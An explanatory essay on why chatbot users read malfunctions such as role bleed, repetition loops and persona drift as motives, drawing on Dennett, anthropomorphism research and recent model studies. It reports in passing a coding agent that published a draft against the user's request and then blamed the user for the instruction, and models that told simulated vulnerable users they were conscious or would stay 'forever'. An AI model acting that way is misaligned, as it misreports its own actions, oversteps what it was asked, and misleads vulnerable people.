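# How Lay Users Explain AI Malfunctions by Motives and Intentions

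## What counts as a mechanical failure and as an intentional explanation

When technology goes wrong, its users can explain the failure in two ways. They can name something in the machine that broke or ran badly, or they can say what the machine wanted, thought or felt, as they would with a person. Psychologists have recorded the second kind of explanation with personal computers and robots. Chatbots are a special case because their faults appear as sentences, and people ordinarily learn about one another's motives through language.

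Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to her landlord about a broken boiler. It writes a decent letter, but then it also writes the tenant's next message for her, which thanks it and asks whether she could stop paying rent, and it answers that question. One explanation is that the chatbot wrote her message because it wanted to turn her against the landlord. Another is that the program failed to stop at the end of the letter and produced a user message because one usually follows an answer in a chat log.

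The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the chatbot has a scheme, it should bring up the rent again whatever she asks about, and the invented messages should appear where they help the scheme. If the program is failing to stop, then when she asks for a soup recipe tomorrow, it will add a message in which she thanks it for the soup, and it will not mention rent. Repairing the stopping rule will also end the fault, without anyone having to change the chatbot's motives. Asking about an unrelated topic such as soup would therefore help her tell the explanations apart, though a startled user may not think to do so.

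The second account describes a *mechanical failure*, which is unwanted output that one can explain in terms of software, text generation or training, without mentioning a goal to produce it. The first is an *intentional explanation*, which explains behaviour by what the agent wanted, believed, felt or decided. "Intentional" has a wider meaning here than "deliberate". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work supplies much of the vocabulary, includes hopes, fears and hunches as well as beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) capitalises the word to distinguish it from what someone intends to do. So "it thought I had finished typing" is an intentional explanation, although the user is not accusing the chatbot of anything.

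Intentional explanations draw on *folk psychology*, the everyday way of explaining people's behavior by their beliefs, desires and intentions. *Mind attribution* means ascribing thoughts, feelings or intentions to something, whether or not it has them. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) defines anthropomorphism in much the same way, but only for nonhuman things. People can give an intentional explanation without attributing a mind, as they do when they say that a printer hates them. How literally users mean such remarks about chatbots is a separate question.

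The word "unwanted" may seem to bring a goal into the definition of mechanical failure. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar point made in 1987 by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that to call an artefact's behaviour a malfunction is to refer to the intentions of its designers or users. That seems right, but these goals belong to people and concern what the artefact should have done. The definition excludes a goal of producing the bad output. If the chatbot's operator had instructed it to talk tenants into rent strikes, the message about rent would have such a goal behind it and would not count as a mechanical failure, even if the tenant did not want it.

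It is hard to describe behaviour without implying goals. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) built a questionnaire that paired photographed scenes of a humanoid robot with two sentences each. One sentence explained the robot's behaviour mechanically, for instance by a malfunction or a calibration, and the other explained it by something like desire or curiosity. Beforehand, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences without the pictures, on a scale from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, while the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. Of the 15 sentences that the team found too ambiguous, 14 were mechanical. Ordinary verbs for behaviour seem to suggest an agent even when the writer is trying to avoid it, though calling the robot "Agent A" in the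 sentences probably added to the effect.

### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot extends a transcript. Its underlying model receives the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the product has fetched as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection rule picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The software adds that token to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. If c is the transcript and x₁, x₂, x₃ are the tokens of a short reply, the probability of the reply is P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂), so each token depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has just produced. Training on a large body of text adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce −log p, where p is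 the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Further training on sample answers and human preferences changes those same weights, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The tenant's lines and the chatbot's lines are parts of one sequence, and the model can continue either.

### What a mechanical cause leaves open

"Mechanical" describes the cause of a fault, not whether the system has a mind. People often conflate the two, arguing that a chatbot cannot believe or want anything because it only predicts tokens. Lin calls that argument a *folk theory* of AI, an informal account people use to make sense of a technology, and thinks it makes the same mistake as the opposite belief that a chatbot has stable goals and feelings. Both treat one real feature of the system as an account of the whole.

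*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a mechanical explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and the mechanical one is better. Often the two don't compete. For example, a woman's neurons and her thirst both explain why she reaches for a glass, and most people see no need to choose between them. Nor is the mechanical explanation always better. "It predicts the next token" fits any output, so it doesn't help predict which output will come. The paper does grant exceptions. A model trained on text full of people describing their experiences can produce such descriptions without having any experiences, and in that case the training explanation does compete with the claim that the model is conscious.

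Lin is more skeptical of chatbots and holds that present systems have no consciousness and no unified beliefs or intentions. But Lin does not base this conclusion on next-token prediction alone either.

In the tenant's case the two explanations do compete, because they give different causes for the soup. If an engineer finds that the stopping rule was missing, then a plot against the landlord was not the reason for the invented message. That finding has no bearing on whether the model has anything that deserves to be called a belief about rent, just as tracing a speaker's hiccups to the diaphragm doesn't show that the speaker has no mind.

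Language models became known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", an error that also has an entirely mechanical cause. Grzankowski and colleagues trace it to tokens and compare it to a limit of perception. The model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to single letters. The error is weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

### Heider and Simmel's moving shapes

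People find motives in things far simpler than a chatbot. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a stop-motion film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a cardboard large triangle, small triangle and disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked the women only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, 31 as people and two as birds. Nineteen told a connected story, and in the most common version two men fight over a girl. The remaining woman described the film in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" towards the end of her account.

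A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers show how far people agree about motives when they are looking for them, but cannot show how readily people see agents. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it, and 33 said the disc entered the rectangle out of fear or for protection. In the final scene, the large triangle strikes the sides of the rectangle until they break, which 34 attributed to anger at the others' escape.

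Waytz quotes Heider's later explanation of why viewers so readily see motives in the film. Taken as bare movement, the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and it acquires a single structure once the viewer supplies motives and feelings. This explanation concerns how attributing motives helps the viewer make sense of the film, and it would hold even if every viewer knew that cardboard feels nothing. (Waytz gives the number of viewers as 30, but the original study reports 34.)

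The film is limited as evidence about malfunctions. Heider and Simmel staged something very like a plot, with a chase and a fight, and the shapes had no job at which they could fail. A chatbot can break down, so its users ought to be able to explain its behavior by mechanical failure instead of motives, an option the film's viewers did not have.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The *physical stance* means working from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature, tracing the electricity from the keystroke to the printed reply. This would work in principle but take too long for anyone to finish. The *design stance* means relying on what the machine was built to do. A person who knows the program can follow its instructions to the same answer, provided that nothing breaks. The *intentional stance* means treating the computer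 as a rational agent. Its opponent works out the best move, given the aim of checkmate and the position on the board, and expects the computer to make it. For example, the opponent might expect the computer not to take a knight because it "knows" that doing so would cost it a rook.

No stance is the correct one for a given object. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the same person may take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He thought the intentional stance was often the only practical one for strong chess programs, because even their designers could no longer follow them from the design stance.

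*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of humanlike AI, presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system really is. This matches Dennett's view in 1971, when he thought it made no difference to the predictions whether one called a computer's states beliefs or something more cautious. Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

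Dennett does not count the lectern in his lecture room as having beliefs and desires, because attributing them to it adds nothing to our predictions. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew it would stay put and chose its desires to fit. A motive that someone makes up after a chatbot's fault, to match only that fault, fails for the same reason.

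### The puzzle about malfunction

Dennett consistently treats malfunction as a reason to move from the intentional stance toward the physical stance. In the 1971 paper, he says that only the physical stance lets us predict a malfunction, unless the builders planned it, and that people generally reserve this stance for breakdowns, as when a computer will not answer because it has no power or is full of flood water. In the 1981 paper, he advises us to "revert to the physical stance" for an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. He also lists malfunction among the things that take a system beyond what the intentional strategy can describe, much as no ordinary wiring diagram fits a partly melted amplifier. Vermaas and colleagues make this an explicit rule that we should move to the design stance if a thing stops behaving rationally, and then to the physical stance if its parts malfunction.

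The wording fits hardware better than software. When a chatbot writes the user's lines, its chips are usually working properly, and an engineer can predict the fault by reading the running program, without using physics. Dennett's framework allows for this, since he accepts design descriptions at several levels of detail and distinguishes malfunctions from "design weaknesses and lapses", where every part works but the design is inadequate. For most chatbot faults, then, the step down from the intentional stance should stop at the design stance, with an explanation in terms of tokens and stopping rules.

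On Dennett's account, people should stop explaining a machine by what it thinks when it malfunctions, but they often start doing so then. Waytz reports that people attributed more mind to their computers if the computers malfunctioned more. Marchesi and colleagues give an example, without data, of a smartphone owner who takes the design stance towards the beep that announces a message. The owner switches to the intentional stance when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, gives a wrong answer, perhaps asking the phone why it is so stupid.

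Dennett's account of failed predictions explains part of the puzzle. He observes that people don't abandon the intentional stance the first time a prediction about someone goes wrong. They first adjust what they suppose the person knows or wants (he can't have heard, he must not know English) and only much later question whether the person is rational at all. A tenant who already thought of the chatbot as a helpful assistant might likewise keep explaining its behavior by its goals, but decide that it is scheming rather than trying to help.

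This accounts for people who already took the intentional stance before anything happened, but not for the phone's owner, who treated it as a device until it failed. It also leaves out a practical difficulty in switching to the design stance, which requires some knowledge of the design. The tenant has used folk psychology since childhood and may never have heard of a token. Ignorance alone could lead people to take the intentional stance, or surprise and harm could also push them towards it, and we can't tell which from Dennett's argument.

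## What happens inside a chatbot when it changes roles, repeats itself or drifts in character

To explain a fault by the chatbot's design, the tenant would need to know a little about how chatbots work. This section covers three faults that produce sentences users can mistake for evidence of a motive. In *role bleed*, a model produces text or speech that belongs to another party in the conversation. In a *repetition loop*, the same words recur because each copy makes the next more probable. In *persona drift*, a model gradually moves away from the character or instructions it started the conversation with.

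### Role bleed in text

The model works on a single string of tokens, so the string has to show who wrote each part. A *chat template*, a short piece of formatting code, places special tokens around each message. One token opens a turn and names its role, such as user or assistant, and another closes it. Developers train the model on conversations in this format, and it learns to produce the closing token, called the end-of-turn token, when an answer is complete. The software around the model follows a *stop rule* that ends generation when this token appears, then waits for the user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if the token never appears, generation continues until the context window (the longest text the model can process) is full.

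The tenant's conversation is one string, shown here with its markers in words: (user's turn opens) Write to my landlord about the boiler. (turn closes) (assistant's turn opens) Dear Mr Hale, the boiler has been out of order since Monday. (turn closes) (user's turn opens) Thank you! Could I stop paying rent? (turn closes). The software should have stopped at the second closing token, where the chatbot's answer was complete. It failed to detect the token and kept running the model, which added a marker for the user and something a grateful tenant might type. If the product strips out the markers before it displays the text, the tenant finds her own side of the conversation inside the chatbot's message and may well think that it is putting words in her mouth.

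A chatbot can start writing the user's side of a conversation even when nothing is wrong with its weights, and researchers even make models do this on purpose. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes a test that gives a chat model a conversation ending with the marker for the user's turn, so that the model writes the user's next message. The test checks whether that message responds sensibly to the answer before it.

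A missing marker at the start of the reply can have a similar effect. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and tools for running them, tells programmers to add the token that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The page says the model "may get confused", which is an intentional explanation. The rest of the passage reminds programmers that chat models only continue a sequence of tokens.

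A chatbot can also look lonely when its software fails to stop it at the end of a reply. In *Not stopping after first generation*, a Hugging Face forum post, Techinix shared raw output from one of Meta's Llama 3 models. The model answered the request, then produced 19 more messages while nobody typed anything. It ended each of its 20 messages with an end-of-turn token, but the software ignored them all. The extra messages all carry the assistant's marker, but they read like both halves of a conversation, with a "You're welcome!" in reply to a thank-you that no user had written. Later the model wrote "Still waiting...", joked that it would not get bored, declared a stalemate and said goodbye.

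The raw string suggests why the chatbot produced those lines. It contains one assistant turn after another and no new request, and in such a transcript a remark about the missing request is likely to come next. Another forum user had fixed the problem by adding the end-of-turn token to the list of tokens at which the software stops. Someone who saw only the chatbot's lines could easily conclude that it was impatient or did not want to be left alone.

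A mistake about who wrote what can do more damage in products that act on a user's behalf. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for the five worst errors in a draft article. The tool found them, then wrote itself an instruction saying the errors were intentional and should stay, and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "no that was your message!" Dwyer's word for that reply is "gaslit", which implies an intention to make someone doubt their own memory.

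The cause of that fault is still unsettled. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) at first blamed the software around the model for labelling the model's own messages as the user's. Readers then reported similar behaviour in other products, including ChatGPT, often when a conversation had nearly filled the context window, which suggests that the models are at fault. The raw string would help to settle the question. If the instruction to publish follows a user marker, the software either put the marker there or let through one that the model had generated. If it follows the assistant's marker, the label was right and the model attributed the instruction to the user anyway.

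### The GPT-4o voice case

Role bleed can also happen in sound. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, a safety report published in August 2024, describes rare cases in testing in which the model's voice mode unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In the recording OpenAI released, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like that of the red teamer, a person OpenAI had engaged to look for faults.

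GPT-4o processes and produces audio with the same neural network that handles text. OpenAI does not explain the outburst, but the most likely explanation is the one that applies to the tenant's letter. The conversation so far contains two voices, and a system that extends recordings can extend either of them. But to the user, a shouted refusal followed by their own voice would suggest defiance and then mockery, or even a theft of identity, and they have no raw text to check.

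OpenAI responded in two ways. During post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot), it used recordings in preset voices, made with voice actors, as examples of correct answers. It also built a separate classifier that checks the output as the model generates it and cuts off the audio, ending the conversation, if the speaker does not match the chosen voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. OpenAI writes in the system card that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model".

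### Repetition loops

Researchers knew that language models could get stuck in loops before most people had used a chatbot. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues showed that models produce bland, repetitive text when the software keeps choosing the most probable continuations. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit them with bringing the problem to wide attention.

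In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied why loops are so hard to leave. They repeated a sentence in a model's input and measured the probability that the model would produce another copy. This probability rose almost every time they added one. They inserted the copies by hand because models do not always get stuck, and the loops that models produce on their own often contain stray tokens. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) gives a short example. A model gave the token "A" a probability of 0.03 after the words "Answer is", but almost 1 once the input contained enough copies of "Answer is A".

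The usual explanation for repetition is that models contain *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever followed them. This helps when a text keeps mentioning the same surname. In a loop, each repetition adds another earlier occurrence with the same continuation, which on this account makes a further repetition more likely.

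Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show how to calculate a loop's chance of surviving. Let Q₁ be the probability that the model completes one more copy, Q₂ the probability that it then completes another, and so on. The chance of at least m further copies is the product Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ. If every copy has the same probability Q, this is Qᵐ, and the average number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q). For 86 further copies, small differences in Q matter enormously:

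| Probability of each next copy | Average number of further copies | Chance of at least 86 further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | about 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 19 | about 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 42% |
| 0.999 | 999 | about 92% |

If the sentence has a 0.9 chance of recurring each time, a run of 86 copies is very unlikely, and a user might reasonably suspect that something other than chance was keeping it going. At 0.99, the odds of such a run are nearly even. The difference is even smaller per token. A ten-token sentence has a 0.9 chance of recurring if each token has a probability of about 0.99, and a 0.99 chance if each has about 0.999.

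In real loops, Q rises as the copies accumulate, so the model is most likely to escape in the first few. Chen and Wang repeated sentences up to 200 times in the inputs of 11 fairly small open models. By the end, the probability of the typical next token was about 0.998 in the model with the weakest effect and closer to 1 in all the others.

The rule for selecting tokens can then make the repetition certain to continue. Many products use *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 and discards the rest. Once the repeated token alone reaches 0.9, all the others are discarded and it is certain to be chosen. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, had no possible alternative continuation over the last ten repetitions. When the software sampled from the full range of tokens,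 this happened to none of the passages. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p to reduce dull and repetitive text, so the same setting can help a model avoid a loop but also keep it in one that has already started.

Part of the reason a model first repeats itself is that repeating is easy. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cite evidence that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain what comes next, and that smaller models do so more often. Pipis and colleagues tested *reasoning models*, which write out long workings before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the software always picked the most probable token, a small model called OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose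 answers it had learned to imitate. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show how a small model trained on a larger model's answers can start repeating itself. Suppose that the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates something it has already established 30% of the time. The right step differs from problem to problem, and the small model has not learned to identify which of five candidates is correct. Training then leads it to spread the 70% evenly over all five, at 14% each. Restating is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30%. If the small model always picks the most probable option, it restates every time, even though most of its training examples moved forward. In one response, the small model worked sensibly on a word puzzle, made little progress,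 and then repeated "the word is the pair sorted" until the end.

The wording just before a loop may also mislead users. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that loops of whole statements often begin after reflective phrases, to which the model suddenly gives unusual weight. A user who reads such a phrase and then the same sentence 50 times could mistake the loop for a person's worrying.

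When a chatbot fills the screen with one repeated sentence, the motive it suggests to users depends on the sentence. Few people would find a motive in a line about sorted pairs, but an apology could seem desperate and a demand could seem obsessive. Google's Gemini became known for loops of self-reproach that looked like despair. Repetition is a strong sign of feeling in a person, who has to decide to say the thing again, but in a model the number of copies mainly reflects how probable each copy made the next. The content of the first copy needs a separate explanation.

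Engineers can suppress loops, but the methods have drawbacks. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, reduces loops, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap because the small models still produced much longer reasoning than their teacher model. Chen and Wang extended a widely used repetition penalty with a term that grows exponentially each time a passage recurs. Across 1,800 responses in structured formats such as tables and lists, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to none. But when users asked for exact repetition, the penalty reduced the models' success rate from above 90% to about 10%, with or without the new term. A user who wanted the same line 20 times might then think the chatbot was refusing out of spite.

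### How researchers measure persona drift

Persona drift usually has no single starting point. The operator of a chatbot typically places a *system prompt*, a set of instructions about character or conduct, at the start of the token string. As the user and the chatbot add text to the string, the instructions make up a smaller share of it and are farther from the newest text.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether a chatbot keeps following its instructions. The researchers gave two copies of the same model different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. One copy might be told to reply only in French and the other to be joyful. To check the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a standard question, such as what to do in London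 as a tourist, and used a program to estimate the probability that the answer was in French. On average, across 200 conversations between copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model followed its own instructions markedly less within the eight rounds and began to follow its partner's.

Li and colleagues hypothesized that the cause was *attention decay*. Attention is how heavily a model weights each earlier token when it computes the next one. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention that went to the system prompt stayed fairly level within each turn but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together.

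The problem persists in newer models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Each model played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four AI judges who had not seen the instructions rated the symptoms in the latest part of the conversation on a clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell by almost three-quarters, from 27.5 to 7.6, by the end of the chat.

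Repeating the full description of the student, or telling the model to remember it, slowed the later part of the decline by 22% to 38%. The best method used a second model to compare recent behaviour with the starting point and write a specific correction. It slowed the decline by 87%, but the score still fell to 18.9. The judges were language models, though they agreed closely with one another. A person chatting with this student might think it had grown bored with the part, or had been faking the symptoms and got careless.

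Drift also varies widely between models. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured it in long coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations. Anthropic's models alone differed by nearly 30% of the scoring range, and some models drifted almost at once while another hardly changed. Replacing the history with a summary, as coding tools do when a session gets too long, did not reliably restore the original character.

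### Drifting away from the Assistant

In the ADHD experiment, the models lost an assigned character. Users are more likely to be alarmed when a chatbot loses its ordinary helpful manner, which is also a character, but one that developers train into it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

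The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also to answer as its ordinary assistant self. In both cases they recorded its *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction in the space of activations, which they called the "Assistant Axis". They could then score any later reply by how far its activations lay towards the assistant's end. To test whether the direction affected the models' behaviour, they pushed the activations along it. When they pushed away from the assistant, the models more often took on other identities. Qwen, for example, gave itself a birthplace and years of work experience.

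The researchers then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users. The three models stayed close to the assistant's end when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one long exchange, a simulated user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen eventually replied, "You're touching the edges of something real". One of the models promised another simulated user, who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever".

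These lines suggest affection, or a hidden self that has finally come out. The measurements don't fit the second reading very well. If a hidden character were gradually emerging, we would expect the model's position to depend heavily on how far it had already moved. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well (it accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation) but was a poor predictor of the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant's end. In one test, Qwen had been playing a broker of insider information, and several ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the assistant's range. It then refused half the time to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently given unethical answers before those questions. The models also didn't share one particular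 character at the far end, since under the same push Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities and Qwen human ones.

The researchers found much the same axis in base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots, and there it favoured helpful human figures such as therapists and consultants. They conclude that post-training moves a model towards this region but "only loosely tethers" it there. These findings do not show that the assistant is the model's real self. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports a related argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character. On that view, the model has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training text, and a long emotional conversation calls up different patterns than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

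The evidence is limited because Lu and colleagues used simulated users and tested three models that were much less capable than the best ones and did no extended reasoning. The causal evidence is stronger. When the researchers kept the activations within the assistant's normal range, two of the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them into harmful roles, without scoring lower on tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with this restriction, Qwen hedged at the end instead of encouraging the user.

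### Software faults and learned tendencies

All these failures are mechanical. Some come from the software that formats the conversation, picks the tokens and decides when to stop, and others come from the model's weights. Lin warns against treating training as a removable filter on top of a neutral model. A tendency learned in training is part of how the model responds to everything.

A software fault can be distinguished from a learned tendency by checking whether the model produced a suitable continuation of the string it received. This is more reliable than checking whether a change of settings removes the fault, since software can also hide a tendency that remains in the weights. In the Llama 3 case, the model generated the end-of-turn token and the software ignored it, so the missed stop is a software fault. In the GPT-4o case, the model itself produced the wrong voice, which makes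 this a learned tendency even though OpenAI's classifier intercepts the result.

Repetition loops usually involve both the model's weights and the software that runs it. The weights make further repetition increasingly likely, while the software's rule for selecting each word determines whether the model can still escape the loop. Sometimes software alone causes the repetition. Anthropic reported that a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning made it "seem forgetful and repetitive", a passage highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

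Persona drift is mostly a learned tendency, so the character can fade even when the template is correct and the stop rule works. Operators can slow the drift with reminders, but no setting would end it. This is close to what Dennett called a design weakness.

The difference affects what a user can learn by testing the chatbot. The tenant's request for a soup recipe would expose a missed stop, but drift away from the assistant character depends on the subject of the conversation. Suppose a chatbot has spent an hour telling her that it loves her, and she tests it by asking for the same recipe. Practical requests tend to bring the ordinary assistant back, so she will probably get a brisk list of ingredients. If she already suspects a hidden self, she may well decide that it has noticed the test and hidden again.

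## Why unpredictable and harmful events make people look for an agent

The tenant knew no more about tokens when the chatbot worked than when it failed by writing her message for her, but while it worked, she used it as a tool and had no reason to ask what it wanted. So her ignorance of the design can't be the only reason she turns to motives once it fails. Something about the failure must prompt her, and psychologists have studied two possibilities, the event's unpredictability and the harm it did.

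In 1757, David Hume tried to explain where religion comes from. He suggested, in a passage Waytz quotes, that people see minds like their own behind natural events because they live in "ignorance of causes" and are "so anxious concerning their future fortune". Hume thought this habit was universal, but Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thinks it varies a great deal, even for one person and one object. In an article from Chicago Booth, the university's business school, he points out that people sometimes just start a car and press the pedal, and at other times pet the dashboard and plead with it.

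### The three-factor theory

In 2007 Epley, Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphize, with three causes.

One cause is *elicited agent knowledge*. People know human beings, and above all themselves, better than anything else, and they use that knowledge to reason about unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, lists body shape, voice and gesture among the features that have this effect. A chatbot may have none of these, but it still resembles a person in writing fluent sentences that begin with "I".

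Another is *sociality motivation*, the wish for company. Epley and his colleagues found that people who scored higher on a loneliness questionnaire were more likely to give human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from the sleeper. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports a direct replication with 178 people and finds that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship weakened the tendency.

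The remaining cause is *effectance motivation*, the wish to understand, predict and control what one is dealing with. The term goes back to a 1959 paper by the psychologist Robert White. Epley again uses the example of the car. When it starts, the driver has nothing to work out, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind".

Of the three causes, effectance is the most likely to change at the moment of a fault. The chatbot's prose was just as humanlike a minute earlier, and the tenant was just as lonely. Humanlike prose and loneliness may well determine who is prone to see a mind in a chatbot, but they don't explain why the tenant started looking for one when she did.

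Waytz offers three possible reasons why attributing a mind to something might satisfy a wish to understand it, and all three can be true together. A motive can join separate events into a pattern, as it did for the viewers of Heider and Simmel's film. Knowing what an agent wants also helps us predict what it will do next. And when we know little about a thing, reasoning from a familiar case is better than having nothing to reason from. The tenant's theory about the landlord fits all three reasons. It connects the thank-you with the question about rent, lets her guess what the chatbot will bring up tomorrow, and relies only on what she already knows about people who meddle.

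Experiments on loss of control support the first of these reasons. In 2008 experiments that Waytz describes, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky gave some participants random feedback on a task or had them write about a time when they lacked control. Those participants were more likely to see objects in images of fuzzy dots, to see stable trends in the stock market, and to believe in conspiracies. People who feel they lack control seem to want a pattern of any kind, including an agent's plan.

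### Unpredictable gadgets and robots

The most thorough test of the effectance idea came in 2010, when Waytz, Epley and four colleagues published a series of studies on computers, gadgets and robots. In the first, a survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more of a mind to them. This is weak evidence about causes, because the study did not manipulate how often the computers malfunctioned. People who already think of a computer as having moods may notice its malfunctions more, remember them longer, or count ordinary slowness as a malfunction. Frequent malfunctions can also be predictable, as when a computer crashes every afternoon, so the correlation might owe as much to annoyance as to any need for an explanation.

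The team then ran three studies comparing gadgets and robots that behaved predictably with ones that did not. In all three, participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. When the researchers scanned participants' brains, judging unpredictable things produced more activity in regions associated with mentalizing, or thinking about what others think and feel. Epley takes this to suggest that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". The scans make it less likely that participants were only choosing colourful words on a questionnaire. But readers of a novel also think about the thoughts of characters they know don't exist, so activity in these regions can't show that participants believed the gadget had a mind.

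These comparisons don't show why the effect occurs. Waytz thinks that unpredictability makes people want to master a thing, and that they attribute a mind to it for that purpose. The Chicago Booth article mentions a simpler possibility, that erratic behaviour looks more human than doing the same thing every time. The effect would then require no motive in the observer and would belong under elicited agent knowledge.

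Another experiment in the series helps to decide between them. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, money for predicting what it would do. Those offered money anthropomorphized the robot more. Payment doesn't change how human a robot looks, so the difference must have come from the participants' greater motivation to predict its behavior.

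 It isn't conclusive, since people with money at stake probably also watch more closely, and close watching might be enough to suggest goals.

Studies outside this series also link unpredictability to anthropomorphism. In a 2011 study by Friederike Eyssel and colleagues, participants who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than those who expected a predictable robot or no interaction. In an earlier study by Epley's group, people watched a video of two dogs and rated the one that moved less predictably as more humanlike. Participants with a strong general desire for control gave both dogs higher ratings. Waytz reports the direction of these results but not their size, so they support the claim that unpredictability matters but don't show how much of a user's reaction it accounts for.

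### Prediction and control

Unpredictable things are often uncontrollable as well, and effectance includes the wish to predict things and the wish to control them. In a 2003 experiment, Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson varied whether participants operated an electromagnet that moved marbles around. All participants then described what the marbles had done. Those who operated the magnet rarely mentioned intentions, while the others used significantly more intentional language.

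Waytz interprets the result to mean that operating the magnet let people predict the marbles' movement, so they didn't need a further cause. But the operators also knew that they were moving the marbles themselves. They already had an agent with intentions to explain the movement, and it would have been odd to add a second one inside the marbles. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people must have control to avoid attributing intentions to the marbles, or whether seeing someone else operate the magnet would be enough.

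The difference between prediction and control matters for chatbots because a user can have one without much of the other. She can stop a reply, delete it or ask for another, but she can't tell what the next one will contain. In a repetition loop, she can predict the forty-first copy of a sentence after seeing 40, but typing "stop" may do nothing. The loop should seem more mechanical the longer it runs if people look for an agent when they can't predict events, but more wilful with each failed request if they do so when they lack control.

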